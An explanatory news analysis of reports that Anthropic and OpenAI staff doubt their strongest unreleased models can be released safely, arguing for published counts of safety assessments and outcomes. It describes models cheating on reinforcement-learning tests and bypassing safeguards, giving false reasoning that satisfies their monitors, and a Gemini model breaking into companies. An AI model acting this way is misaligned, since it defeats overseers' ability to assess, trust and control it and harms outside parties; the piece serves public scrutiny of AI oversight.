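On 24 November Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Axios relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the companies should keep future models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

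The sources described two technical problems. In reinforcement learning, developers reward models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, including by bypassing safeguards. Researchers have also supervised models by reading their written reasoning, but the most advanced models now show less of it and sometimes give false explanations that satisfy the people checking them. The second problem weakens the assessments, because a model that misleads its monitors may also pass tests it should fail.

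The sources are unnamed, so readers can't judge how senior they are or whether they have seen the test results. Alarmed employees also have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. Some of the sources told Axios they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the Axios report includes no response from executives to that particular charge.

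There is firmer evidence that concern is widespread. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI. According to Infobae, the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But the signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and the letter doesn't confirm what Axios's sources said about particular models.

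In their reported replies, the companies did not dispute that their unreleased models were harder to control. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This last point matters because a company can still get much of a model's value without selling it. Exame reports that a mathematician used a research version of Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A withheld model can also help build its successor. Withholding a model from customers therefore removes less of the risk than shutting it down would, and costs the company less.

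Exame found no general halt to releases at either company. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and a related model, GPT-6.2 Sol, a week before the Axios report, and began offering another version of Sol in ChatGPT the day before it. The employees were worried about other systems that had not been released, so these releases don't show that they were wrong. A company can hold back its strongest models while selling slightly weaker ones.

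### Decisions that nobody announces

A company that releases a model despite a worrying assessment has little reason to say so. Suppose a company's assessments find serious weaknesses in 10 models, and it delays three and releases the other seven unchanged. If it announces only the delays, outsiders see three bad findings and three delays, and may conclude that it always acts on bad findings, when it did so only 30% of the time.

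Some delays also go unannounced, because explaining one means admitting that a model failed. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and it was October before Amodei gave his account of how long Anthropic had held Mythos back. Outsiders can't detect a delay if the company never published the original date. They are likely to miss incidents as well. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU. If that incident changed any of Google's decisions over the summer, outsiders could not have connected the two.

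Even announced decisions are difficult to check. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when pretraining begins. Tech Trenches still believes the company moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is a good reason to believe the delay happened, but it is weaker support for Anthropic's explanation of the delay, because investors can more easily prove that a company misstated its schedule than that it misdescribed its motives.

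The outside evaluators now working inside both companies may help, although Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says they don't have the full employee-like access the companies promised. At OpenAI, the research group Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An evaluator in that position could report that an assessment worried staff and that the company went ahead anyway, even if the details stayed secret.

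Each company could publish how many assessments it finished in a quarter, how many found a weakness, and how many of those led to added safeguards, a delayed release, a halt in training or no change. These counts would reveal more than another account of a single delay. They would not expose research secrets, and an evaluator could check them against internal records. They could also help companies such as OpenAI, which complains that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.
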